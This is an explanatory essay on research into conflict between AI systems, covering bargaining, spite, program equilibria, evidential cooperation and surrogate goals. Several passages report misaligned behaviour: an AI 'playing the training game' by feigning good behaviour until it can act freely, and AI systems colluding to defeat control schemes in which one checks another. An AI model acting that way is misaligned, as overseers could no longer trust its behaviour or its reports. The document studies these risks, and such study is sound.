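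Even if machines could bargain well, the people in charge of them might not. Clifton points to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people typically reject splits they consider unfair. This is equivalent to carrying out the threat in the threat game, because the player accepts a loss to hurt someone who can no longer change what they did. AI systems that learn from people, or that train in competition with one another, might pick up similar habits.

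Rejecting bad offers is not clearly a defect. People known to do it tend to get better offers, and bullies could easily exploit a world in which everyone accepted every offer. Rejection becomes more dangerous when the two sides disagree about what is fair, or when refusing means war rather than losing a little money. The "fixed-pie error" is more clearly a failing. Human negotiators often think that one side's gain must be the other's loss, so they miss deals that both sides would like and that a simple calculation would find.

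### Would capable AI systems avoid conflict anyway?

Many people who think about advanced AI find it implausible that capable systems would end up in costly conflict. They argue that very intelligent systems would find a way to avoid conflict because it is so wasteful, and that systems that do what people want wouldn't start wars nobody wants.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) sets out what would have to be true for these replies to fail. First, AI systems must be likely to get into conflict by default, either because they aren't capable enough to avoid it or because conflict isn't costly to them. Second, there must be useful work to do beyond ordinary alignment work, either because intent alignment (AI systems trying to do what their operators want) isn't enough to prevent conflict or because conflict can be reduced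 without it.

Clifton and colleagues assume without argument that the expected losses from AI conflict are large enough to be worth thinking about. They add that the case for their work seems stronger for people who prioritize s-risks. They expect that most readers who disagree with them will do so because they think the relevant scenarios are unlikely rather than impossible.

There is a good argument against the claim that capabilities aren't sufficient to avoid costly conflict. Advanced AI systems might solve the problem of private information by letting rivals inspect copies of them, and the problem of commitment by agreeing to build a joint successor that would carry out a treaty. The governance researcher Allan Dafoe gave the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" to the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI.

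Clifton gives several reasons why this might not happen in time. An AI that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall behind its competitors. AIs may also be able to start a devastating conflict well before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. And some facts about a very complex civilisation, such as how willing it is to fight, might take too many resources for anyone to verify, however advanced.

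The first two reasons apply mainly to a transitional period. They would matter much less if that period were short, if one AI were far ahead of the others, or if human governments could still restrain their systems. The argument about complexity could apply for much longer, but it concerns civilisations we know almost nothing about.

Incompatible commitments are harder to dismiss as a cause of conflict, because the ability to make and verify promises doesn't by itself remove them. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), argues that critics often confuse problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which binding promises solve, with problems like Chicken, in which players can use binding promises against each other. A side that expects the other to back down may find the risk of war worth taking, even though both sides will wish they had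 settled if war breaks out.

One common answer is to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. If a rival demands six units out of ten, you could accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The rival would then get slightly less than five units on average, so it would have done better to ask for half. This policy discourages exploitation, and small disagreements about fairness rarely lead to conflict.

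This policy is attractive, but it works only if the rival knows about it and responds to it. DiGiovanni points out that you refused to let your demand depend on the rival's to avoid being exploited, and that the rival may have done the same. If it has already committed to six units, you will end up in conflict about one time in six. Even if very capable AI systems all settle on the same idea of fairness, they could have learned to bargain with different opponents and have different expectations about new ones.

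Some people hope that "updateless" AI systems would escape commitment races. An updateless agent acts on the plan it would have chosen before it learned certain facts, so it can gain the advantages of an early commitment without rushing to make one. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent careless commitments. But if two such agents both ignore what they have learned about the other's demand, they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's choices. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, address the related danger that an early AI might commit itself before it has thought of some important possibility. They describe agents that reconsider their plans when they become aware of possibilities they hadn't considered.

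DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He thinks fair demands will be more common than aggressive ones because they are less risky, and he objects mainly to how confidently others rule conflict out. So there is a good case that intelligence doesn't guarantee peace, but it is much less clear that war is likely.

In more extreme cases, conflict might not be costly to the AI systems themselves. An AI might want only to frustrate another agent, or might prefer punishing a rival forever to accepting a settlement it considers second best. There may then be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Clifton considers preferences this extreme quite unlikely at first sight. Weaker versions could still matter, because an AI that is a little spiteful or enjoys taking risks will accept fewer settlements and has more opportunities to fail to reach one.

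### Would alignment be enough?

Even if intent alignment succeeds, people could still order their AI systems to fight, but that is a problem with people's motives, and Clifton and colleagues set it aside. They focus on "unendorsed" conflict, which results from decisions that none of the people behind the AI systems would endorse after suitable reflection. They admit this definition is vague. It is especially hard to apply to a war that each government would have regretted for a different reason.

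An aligned AI should want to ask its operators before it does anything irreversible, which is a strong reason to expect that aligned AIs will rarely end up in costly conflict. Clifton and colleagues describe several ways this safeguard might fail. Developers could lock in a design that leaves an AI unable to make credible promises or safely reveal what it knows. An AI that helps its operators think about a dispute could gradually and unintentionally distort what they want. A catastrophe could also leave the operators unable to correct an AI that has misunderstood them.

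These scenarios are possible, but they all require another failure after people have solved the hardest part of alignment. People with aligned AI systems could also ask those systems to study bargaining, and would probably learn more in a few weeks than human researchers could in years. This makes it hard to justify working now on questions that can wait.

It is easier to justify work on the decisions these teams would face before their AI assistants had time to help. Clifton suggests an "overseer's manual" that would explain which kinds of reasoning about commitments people should encourage or discourage in their AI systems. The manual would only have to keep people from making a catastrophic commitment before they understood bargaining better.

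The fourth claim is about a world in which alignment fails. An AI takeover might then be unavoidable, but people concerned about s-risks still care what happens next, because a misaligned AI in conflict with others could bring about something worse than extinction. Clifton and colleagues think it may be possible to make such an AI less inclined to conflict, even if nobody can give it the intended goals.

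A misaligned AI may learn to "play the training game", behaving well because good behaviour earns a high score and eventually allows it to act freely. Its real goals would then no longer change much, so developers would have to influence them earlier. The authors hope that broad features of early training, such as whether an AI gains by hurting others, could affect those goals in a predictable direction.

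### Spite

Spite is the clearest example of a trait that developers might try to prevent in this way. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. This definition includes general malice, hatred of a particular group and a desire for revenge, but not punishing someone only to deter others.

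A spiteful AI might create suffering because it values harming others. It would also find it harder to reach a settlement, because it would see the damage war does to the other side as a benefit. In the earlier example of the territory worth 100, the countries could settle on anything from 40 to 80 for the stronger side. If each country dislikes the other's gains half as much as it values its own, this range shrinks to roughly 53 to 67. If each dislikes the other's gains as much as it values its own, only the 60–40 division is left, and neither country prefers it to war.

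Macé and colleagues suggest several ways in which training could produce spite. If developers keep only the AI that scores highest in a group, an AI can succeed by lowering the others' scores. Spite could also help an AI in bargaining, because others would believe it was willing to fight at a loss and would give it what it wanted. An AI that imitates people might copy their vengefulness. A policy of excessive punishment, such as endless retaliation, could also survive training if the threat of it makes every AI cooperate, because the punishment would never be carried out and so never corrected.

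The comparison with people makes this somewhat plausible. Macé and colleagues note that unconditional malice is rare among humans, while a desire to punish wrongdoing is found everywhere. Evolution may have favoured revenge because it deters attacks. Yet psychologists who reviewed the evidence found that people often don't seem to be thinking about deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. If this is right, a useful tendency to punish can turn into a desire to punish for its own sake. AI training differs from evolution in many ways, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how often the same thing would happen in machines.

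A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* pointed out that spite in humans correlates with other "dark" traits, such as psychopathy and sadism. If the same is true of AI systems, measures against one trait might reduce the others.

Some proposed remedies are simple. Developers could judge AI systems by how well they do rather than whether they beat others, use fewer games in which one player's gain is another's loss, and remove examples of pointless revenge from the training data. They would have to do this without making the systems less capable or removing the willingness to punish that protects an AI from exploitation. A rival that knows an aligned AI isn't spiteful might offer it a worse deal, but Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because the rival may not know or may already have committed itself. They think reducing spite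 is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

A more basic problem is that work on spite is most useful if alignment fails, which is when developers have the least control over what an AI wants. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. If an AI's final goals grow out of motives it acquires early in training, developers must be able to predict which motives it will acquire and how these will turn into goals. If early motives don't matter much, a less competitive training objective will help only if the AI comes to want what that objective rewards and doesn't just pretend to.

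Nobody knew in 2023 whether either condition would hold, and the Center's researchers were not confident that anyone could reduce spite in a misaligned AI. They kept working on it because nothing in the alignment research they had read ruled it out, and because some of the measures might be easy enough for developers to adopt anyway. They would lose interest if, for example, it turned out that an AI's final goals never include a desire to harm others, even when its early motives do.

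## What changes when AI systems can read or predict one another?

Many of the failures described so far happen because one side can't tell what the other will do, or can't rely on its promises. AI systems might avoid some of them by showing each other the code that makes their decisions. Clifton wanted more research on this and on the stranger possibility that agents with no contact could cooperate because they reason in similar ways.

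### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other programs' source code before it picks an action for its player. Researchers described such games in the 1980s, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

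Suppose both suspects submit this program. The two texts match, so both stay silent and each serves one year. If one suspect submits anything else, the texts differ and the other suspect's program informs. The first suspect then serves at least two years, so neither suspect can gain by switching. The two identical programs are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium was for both suspects to inform.

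Mutual defection is still possible, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to minimise their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is −2. So one player could cooperate 60 per cent of the time and demand that the other always cooperate, which would give the first player −0.6 on average and the second −1.8. The second player would accept this, because the first player's program defects against any other program, leaving the second player with −2 at best.

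Reading each other's code therefore makes better outcomes possible, but it doesn't determine which one the players will get. This matters more in Chicken. If both drivers submit "swerve if the other program is identical, otherwise drive on", both swerve and neither can gain by switching. But a driver might submit a program that always drives on, hoping that the other's program gives way. If the other driver has submitted the conditional program, they crash. Players can make incompatible demands through their programs just as they could through their actions. CLR's later work on renegotiation addresses this problem.

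### Cooperation that survives a change of spelling

A more obvious weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that one extra space in either player's copy makes both players defect. They also defect if one player words the same rule differently, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two people who talk beforehand can agree on a text, but rival developers who build complicated AI systems years apart are unlikely to produce identical code.

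A natural alternative is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018) solves this problem in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it.

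Suppose this probability is 5 per cent. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of stopping, so the chain is about 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each earlier program copies the one after it, so both players cooperate. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, the other program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, and the defector averages −1.9 instead of −1. With Clifton's payoffs, the program is in equilibrium with itself as long as the probability is below one half.

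Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's move from the previous round. Here the previous round is simulated. He also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs in the same way. The programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how exploitable they are.

Programs can also use proofs instead of simulations. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at MIRI, describes programs whose basic rule is to cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, and otherwise to defect. Two such programs can cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, even though the method looks just as circular as simulation, since each program seems to need the other's proof first. By this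 theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

If the statement "both programs cooperate" is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this if-then claim, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

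The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each one instead looks for a proof that the other will defect, and defects if it finds one, the same reasoning leads both to defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since put this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also settles an open question about what happens when these two kinds of program meet.

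*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, shows that a program that relies on simulation cooperates with one that relies on proofs. This is encouraging for developers who can't coordinate on a single design, although they still have to agree on what counts as cooperation.

Each approach has practical problems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that simulation is easy to implement and works on programs that are hard to interpret, which is an advantage if the programs are neural networks. But with three players, each program has to simulate two others. If the chance of stopping is 5 per cent, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. Oesterheld's program also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though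 it could exploit them.

In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld wondered how many real programs anyone could prove things about. He and Filan both treat proofs partly as a metaphor for agents who have good reasons for their beliefs about each other. It is unclear whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for such beliefs.

An AI system that can read another's code may also be unable to verify that the other system will act on it. Clifton imagines two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program controls which button the other presses. Clifton suggests that physical versions of zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a fact without revealing anything else, might help with this problem.

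Even with a reliable method, some parties will prefer secrecy. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity publishing the code of the AI system that divides up its donations, so that others can respond to it. Stock-trading firms already leave many decisions to software, but they keep the code secret because one firm's gain is largely another's loss.

### Secrets, threats and collusion

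Program games were originally about players who know everything relevant except what the others will do. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extended them to players with private information, which is one of Fearon's two main explanations for war.

In the earlier example, country B doesn't know whether country A is strong, so it makes a low offer that leads to war if A is strong. Suppose A could let in inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also find out which of its two bases is undefended. B would gain 15 by raiding the undefended base and lose 20 by raiding the defended one, so it won't raid on a guess. If B knew which base was undefended, it would raid that base and A would lose 30.

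If A is strong, it expects 40 from war. If it let the inspectors in, B would offer it 40, but the raid would leave it with only 10. So A keeps them out and the two go to war, though B expects only 20 from it. Both would have been better off with an equal split and no raid. DiGiovanni and Clifton use a similar example, with different numbers, to explain why being able to prove one's strength isn't always enough to prevent war.

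Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. A's program discloses the information only to a program that will accept the agreed split and leave the base alone. B's program makes the agreed offer only if A discloses. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that with such commitments, an equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets from it. This includes outcomes in which nothing is wasted. An earlier result by the economist Françoise Forges allowed conditional commitments but no verified disclosure, so it covered only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about their secrets.

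The conference version, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), also describes a program that implements this. It extends Oesterheld's idea and keeps the number of simulations from growing out of control by having all the programs use the same source of random numbers, so that they stop at the same point. The small chance of unconditional cooperation can be exploited, but if that chance is 1 per cent, a player can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff by switching to another program.

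An AI that shares its source code might also reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from that information. Alternatively, copies of the AI systems could inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if any copy tries to send out something it shouldn't. DiGiovanni and Clifton admit that no current AI system or human institution has the abilities their theorem requires. Independent developers might also build commitment devices that can't verify one another, or aim for different outcomes because they disagree about what is fair.

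Clifton worries that transparency can also help those who make threats. If a threatener's code is written to punish any refusal, the threat becomes credible once the target reads that code. A target can likewise deter threats if its code is written to refuse all of them and the threatener can read it. Reading the other player's code helps a player who can still respond, but it comes too late if both have already committed to what they will do.

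Clifton also raises the possibility that AI systems will become harder for people to understand over time. If so, a system might have a reason to commit early, while others can still verify its commitments, which would add to the pressure of a commitment race. To learn when mutual inspection works, Clifton suggests looking at cases like the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets states fly over one another's territory to monitor military activity.

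Finally, cooperation between AI systems may be bad for everyone else. Some proposals for keeping AI under control rely on one system to check or argue against another, and these proposals fail if the two collude. Duclaux and colleagues model collusion as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. A developer who wants AI systems to avoid war with one another, but also to report one another's misbehaviour, can't simply make them as transparent as possible.

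### When one choice is evidence of another

Tennenholtz's program cooperates with its exact copies, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) treats it as a case of cooperation based on similarity. Some philosophers think sufficiently similar agents should cooperate even if they can't read each other's code. Whether they are right depends on what it means for an outcome to depend on a choice.

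Decision theories usually tell an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which means the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Clifton writes this roughly as follows:

EU(a) = Σ P(a → o) × u(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, u(o) is how good that outcome is, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The arrow stands for the kind of dependence between action and outcome that the decision theory uses. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the action, so it also includes what the action indicates about things the agent can't affect.

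The difference shows up in a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s. In Clifton's version, 20 people get the same letter and must reply C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to one another. Each C gives every other player $2. Each D gives the person who sends it $5. The letter tells them that they were all chosen for their skill at reasoning about odd situations like this, and each cares only about their own money.

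If everyone cooperates, each player gets $2 from each of the other 19, or $38. If everyone defects, each gets $5. But a player cannot affect the others' replies, and gets $5 more by defecting whatever those replies are. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting.

On the evidential view, a player should compare the probability p that the others cooperate if she does with the probability q that they cooperate if she doesn't. Cooperating is worth 38p dollars on average, and defecting is worth 38q + 5. So cooperating is better if p − q is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. For example, if p is 60 per cent and q is 40 per cent, she expects $22.80 from cooperating and $20.20 from defecting. If p is 55 per cent and q is 45 per cent, she should defect.

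It is hard to know whether a person can infer much from her own choice about what 19 strangers will choose. Clifton mentions several ways one agent's choice might be evidence about the choices of others. The agents may tend to make the same decisions across some class of problems, they may have similar source code, or the choice may be evidence about how many agents act this way in similar situations. Oesterheld thinks such reasoning is much easier to apply to AI than to people, because copies of the same program commonly interact.

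A common objection to evidential decision theory is that it confuses signs with causes. Suppose a gene causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up smoking, since smoking is a sign of having the gene, even though quitting would not prevent cancer. Defenders reply that a person who notices her craving already has evidence that she carries the gene, and her choice adds none. This reply may be right, but it could also weaken the case for evidential cooperation, because a player who knows her own motives well might likewise learn little more about the other players from her final choice.

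A third approach is functional decision theory, which AI safety researchers developed. An agent using it evaluates each option by considering what would happen if every system running the same decision procedure chose that option. Under this theory, exact copies should cooperate, but applying it to different systems would still require a criterion for when they count as running the same procedure.

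Clifton assumes for this part of the agenda that causal decision theory is wrong. One reason is that causal decision theorists are vulnerable to certain kinds of exploitation. Another is the "evidentialist wager", which applies to people who aren't sure which theory is correct. More is at stake in their choices if evidential decision theory is correct, because those choices may then matter not only for what they cause but also as evidence about the choices of a vast number of similar agents. They should therefore give the evidential theory a lot of weight even if they think it is probably false. Clifton suggests that handling such decisions correctly may be even more important for AI systems than having the right goals.

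### Cooperation across a large universe

The shift in probability needed for cooperation gets smaller as the number of players grows. With 1,001 players in Hofstadter's game, it is only a quarter of a percentage point. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies this reasoning to the universe. If the universe is large or infinite, it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but are too far away for us ever to affect. Some of them will have different values from ours. If each of them gives some weight to what the others value, all of them may do better by their own values, as Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists do when they compromise.

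This could affect what altruists do now. According to Oesterheld, moral advocacy, one of the main alternatives to working on conflict, could be less useful than it looks. Promoting one's own moral values is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are promoting theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem between agents who don't know one another's values or circumstances. In this model, an agent who compromises gets evidence that agents with other values are helping her, but also that agents who share her values are devoting fewer resources to those values. Suppose a compromise gains her 3 units for each agent with other values and loses her 1 unit for each agent who shares hers. Then it is worthwhile only if she thinks at least a quarter of the agents have other values.

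The gains from cooperation shrink quickly if an agent thinks most others share its goals. Suppose there are two groups of agents with different goals, and the value of spending on a goal rises with the square root of the amount spent. If each agent thinks the others are equally likely to belong to either group, the best symmetrical compromise improves on no cooperation by about 41 per cent. If each thinks there is only a one in four chance that another agent belongs to the other group, the gain is about 5 per cent, and at one in ten it is 0.6 per cent. Each agent expects less from the other group, both because fewer agents are likely to belong to it and because its members have reason to give less. Treutlein found that the gains fall more slowly when returns are logarithmic.

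Agents willing to compromise must still pick the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution might be a natural choice. But that solution depends on what each agent would get without a deal, and it is unclear what this means when nobody is bargaining. Some groups might also do better by cooperating only among themselves. In some cases, two agents' cooperation harms a third so much that the third would have preferred no cooperation.

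Treutlein uses the term "dependency equilibrium" to describe how agents might act when their choices are evidence about each other. In a dependency equilibrium, every action is the best one given what it implies about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. Treutlein proved that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation is therefore possible, as in program games, but the benefits could be shared in many ways.

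In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), DiGiovanni doubts that the idea should influence what humans or early AI systems do, and thinks this doubt probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which an agent's choices plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't.

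If this is right, it makes compromise much less attractive. Suppose there are as many agents with other values as with one's own, but one's choice is ten times stronger as evidence about what the like-minded agents will choose. Then a compromise would have to gain ten times as much from each agent with other values as it loses from each like-minded one. ECL would still be possible in principle, but people who can't estimate these correlations even roughly have little reason to change their plans because of it. Clifton, too, presented ECL as needing much more work before anyone could treat it as a serious possibility.

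### Acting without knowing the consequences

Real agents have limited time and computing power, so even in a program game, an AI that reads another's code may not be able to work out what the code will do. Standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it believes, and Clifton wanted a theory of decision-making that drops this assumption. An agent also can't consider every possibility. If it suspects that its picture of the world is badly wrong, it should hesitate to bind itself to a plan based on that picture. *Open-minded updatelessness* offers one response to this danger, which is to let agents reconsider their plans.

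People trying to improve the far future are in a similar position. Suppose research on AI conflict might prevent a terrible war or might make threats more effective. Whether it is expected to do more good than harm depends on which reasonable set of probabilities the researcher uses, and the researcher has no good grounds for choosing one over another. Philosophers call someone in this position clueless about whether to go ahead.

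*Bracketing Cluelessness*, which Clifton co-wrote, proposes that such a person set aside, or "bracket", the consequences they are clueless about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary describes two ways to do this. In "bottom-up" bracketing, one sets aside each individual for whom one has no idea what would be best, and decides based on the rest. In "top-down" bracketing, one looks for the largest groups about which one is not clueless, and decides based on what would be best for them.

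Bottom-up bracketing can fail to favour an action that top-down bracketing supports, even when the action is certain to give a better total result. Imagine an action that gives 2 units to either Ann or Bob and takes 1 from the other, with no way to tell who will gain. We are clueless about its effect on each of them, so bottom-up bracketing sets both effects aside and gives no reason to take the action. But together they are certain to gain 1 unit, so top-down bracketing supports it.

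Both methods can also rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone with such preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural way of applying bracketing to a series of choices prevents this.

Their conclusion favouring neartermism (focusing on the near future) over longtermism (prioritising the far future) is a serious problem for the original case for the agenda. If nobody can tell whether research on AI conflict will increase or reduce far-future suffering, the scale of that suffering is no longer a reason to do the research. Clifton's own list of ways the work could backfire makes this objection harder to dismiss.

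Rejecting bracketing wouldn't be enough to save the case for the research. A person who is clueless about the far future and refuses to set it aside still has no reason to think the research is better than doing something else. The original argument requires grounds for believing that the work does more good than harm in the long run. Someone with a definite view about this, even a tentative one, isn't clueless in the relevant sense and can still accept the argument.

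There is also a case for the agenda that doesn't depend on the far future. If powerful AI systems come into conflict within the next few decades, many of the victims will be people alive now, and it may be easier to judge what would help them. But the agenda then has to be weighed against other ways of helping people in the near term, without counting the astronomical number of beings who may exist in the far future. CLR still works on the long-term future, and says it aims to find interventions that look beneficial even after accounting for its deep uncertainty.

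## Can bargaining be changed so that failed negotiations do less harm?

AI systems that can make binding promises and read each other's code may still make incompatible demands. Clifton's agenda therefore proposes research on ways of bargaining, such as a more careful kind of threat, that would make a breakdown less likely or less destructive.

### Careful commitments

Suppose two AI systems want a prize worth 1 to each of them, and each can commit to attacking the other unless it gets the whole prize. If only one commits, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they share the prize and get 0.5 each. If both do, they fight and get −4.5 each. This is a version of Chicken, and in the equilibrium where both AIs choose at random, each commits one time in ten and gets 0.45 on average.

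Clifton adds the option of committing to attack only if the other side refuses a stated split. An AI that expects 0.45 from the original game should prefer any split that gives it more, so both AIs would do better with any division between 45–55 and 55–45. If both choose the split using the same theory of fair bargaining, such as the Nash solution, they will propose the same split and neither will have to attack.

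But suppose one AI considers an even split fair, while the other thinks it should get 54 per cent because it has more use for the prize. Either split would be better for both than the original game. Yet each AI has committed to attack if the other refuses its split, so they go to war over 4 per cent of the prize. Slightly different estimates of the payoffs could have the same effect. Clifton therefore calls the mechanism brittle. He also notes that people in bargaining experiments often settle on divisions other than those theorists recommend, so a shared theory of fairness seems unlikely when humans are involved.

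The AIs could instead commit to a procedure, such as taking turns to make offers. That would allow for small disagreements, although the AIs would have to agree on the procedure. The figure of 0.45 is also open to dispute, because Chicken has two other equilibria, and an AI that expects the other to give way will want nearly the whole prize.

### Surrogate goals

Because bargaining will sometimes fail, another approach is to try to make the failure harmless. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017 in the first public post about them, CLR's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

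In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob could demand money and threaten to kill her. To prevent this, Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob believes her, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice takes this as seriously as a threat to her life and may well pay. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

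Bob can still extort money from Alice and become more powerful as a result. The surrogate goal only changes what happens when she refuses and he carries out the threat.

Clifton works this out for the threat game, in which Target now sends a representative with a surrogate goal. The table shows what Target and Threatener get, judged by what Target really values.

| | Threaten true goal | Threaten surrogate goal | No threat |
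|---|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Refuse** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

The representative values an attack on either the surrogate goal or the true goal at −10, so it has the same reason to give in to either threat. If it gives in, Threatener gets 5 from either threat. If it refuses, Threatener loses 1.9 by carrying out the surrogate threat, compared with 2 for the threat against the true goal. So Threatener never does worse by threatening the surrogate goal, and sometimes does slightly better.

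If the representative refuses half the time, the surrogate goal reduces Target's expected loss per threat from 7.5 to 2.5. It also raises Threatener's expected gain slightly, from 1.5 to 1.55. This increase is needed to make Threatener switch, but it also makes threats slightly more attractive in general. A threat is profitable if Target refuses less than about 71.4 per cent of the time without the surrogate goal, or less than about 72.5 per cent with it.

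Baumann thinks a good surrogate goal should change the appeal of threats as little as possible. Extortionists gain resources if the goal makes threats more attractive, but if it makes threats less attractive, they have a reason to punish the agent for adopting it. They would aim that punishment at what the agent originally cared about.

The goal should also concern something that is rare, so that it doesn't distract Alice from her other goals, and unrelated to those goals. Preventing murder would be a bad choice, because Bob could threaten both that goal and her survival by threatening to kill her. And if Alice minds bigger spheres more, Bob can strengthen his threat by choosing a bigger sphere instead of threatening her life as well.

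### Obstacles to using them

Bob has to believe that Alice's goals have changed, or he will keep threatening her original ones. But once they have changed, she would rather he didn't know, because telling people that she hates platinum spheres invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or giving an AI its surrogate goal from the start. Clifton expects that others won't be able to identify advanced AI systems' goals easily, so these systems may have to demonstrate a surrogate goal through their behaviour, which could set back their real goals. A zero-knowledge proof might let an AI reveal its surrogate goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat.

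An agent might also adopt surrogate goals repeatedly. Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, and then another. Threatener has to lose slightly less by carrying out a threat against each new surrogate than against the last. If that loss falls by 0.1 each time, as in Clifton's table, it reaches zero after twenty rounds, and Threatener then has nothing to lose by making threats.

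Yudkowsky thought this problem defeated the idea. Baumann replies that Alice could commit to keeping her new goals, though a simple ban on changing them might also prevent useful changes later. An updateless agent may not need to change its goals. It can treat threats against the sphere as serious because that is the best policy for protecting what it already values.

Target may find it harder to be as willing to give in to surrogate threats as to threats against its true goal. Refusing a surrogate threat doesn't put anything Target really cares about at risk, so Target is tempted to refuse more often. But if Target refuses half of all threats against its true goal, Threatener can expect 1.5 from such a threat. Threatener can expect at least that much from a surrogate threat only if Target refuses it no more than about 50.7 per cent of the time. If Target refuses more often than that, Threatener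 does better by threatening the true goal.

All these calculations assume that Target knows how much Threatener loses from threats. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who has private information about this, such as how badly third parties would react. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this problem as one of two key obstacles.

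For example, suppose threateners lose 2 units if they attack Target's true goal. If they attack the surrogate goal, some lose 1 unit more than average and others lose 1 unit less. To deflect threats from the first group, Target needs a surrogate for which the average loss is less than 1, so that this group loses less than 2. But then the second group would gain by attacking the surrogate. So Target must either leave some threats aimed at its true goal or make threats more attractive to some threateners.

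Other people's goals complicate this further, because a threat to Alice's life also puts pressure on relatives who want her to live. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob may prefer to keep threatening Alice's life. If they all adopt the same one, relatives who cared less about the original threat may end up paying as a result. Baumann suggests that agents could choose surrogate goals that are as similar to each other as their original goals are, but doesn't know how a large number of agents would coordinate on this.

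### The temptation to get tougher

In 2021 Vojtěch Kovařík, a game theorist, formalised a broader objection with a story about bandits and a caravan. The caravan carries goods worth 10, and each side needs 1 for food. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, 2 units are lost in the commotion and the two sides split the rest, which leaves each with 3 after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and leaves the caravan with −2.

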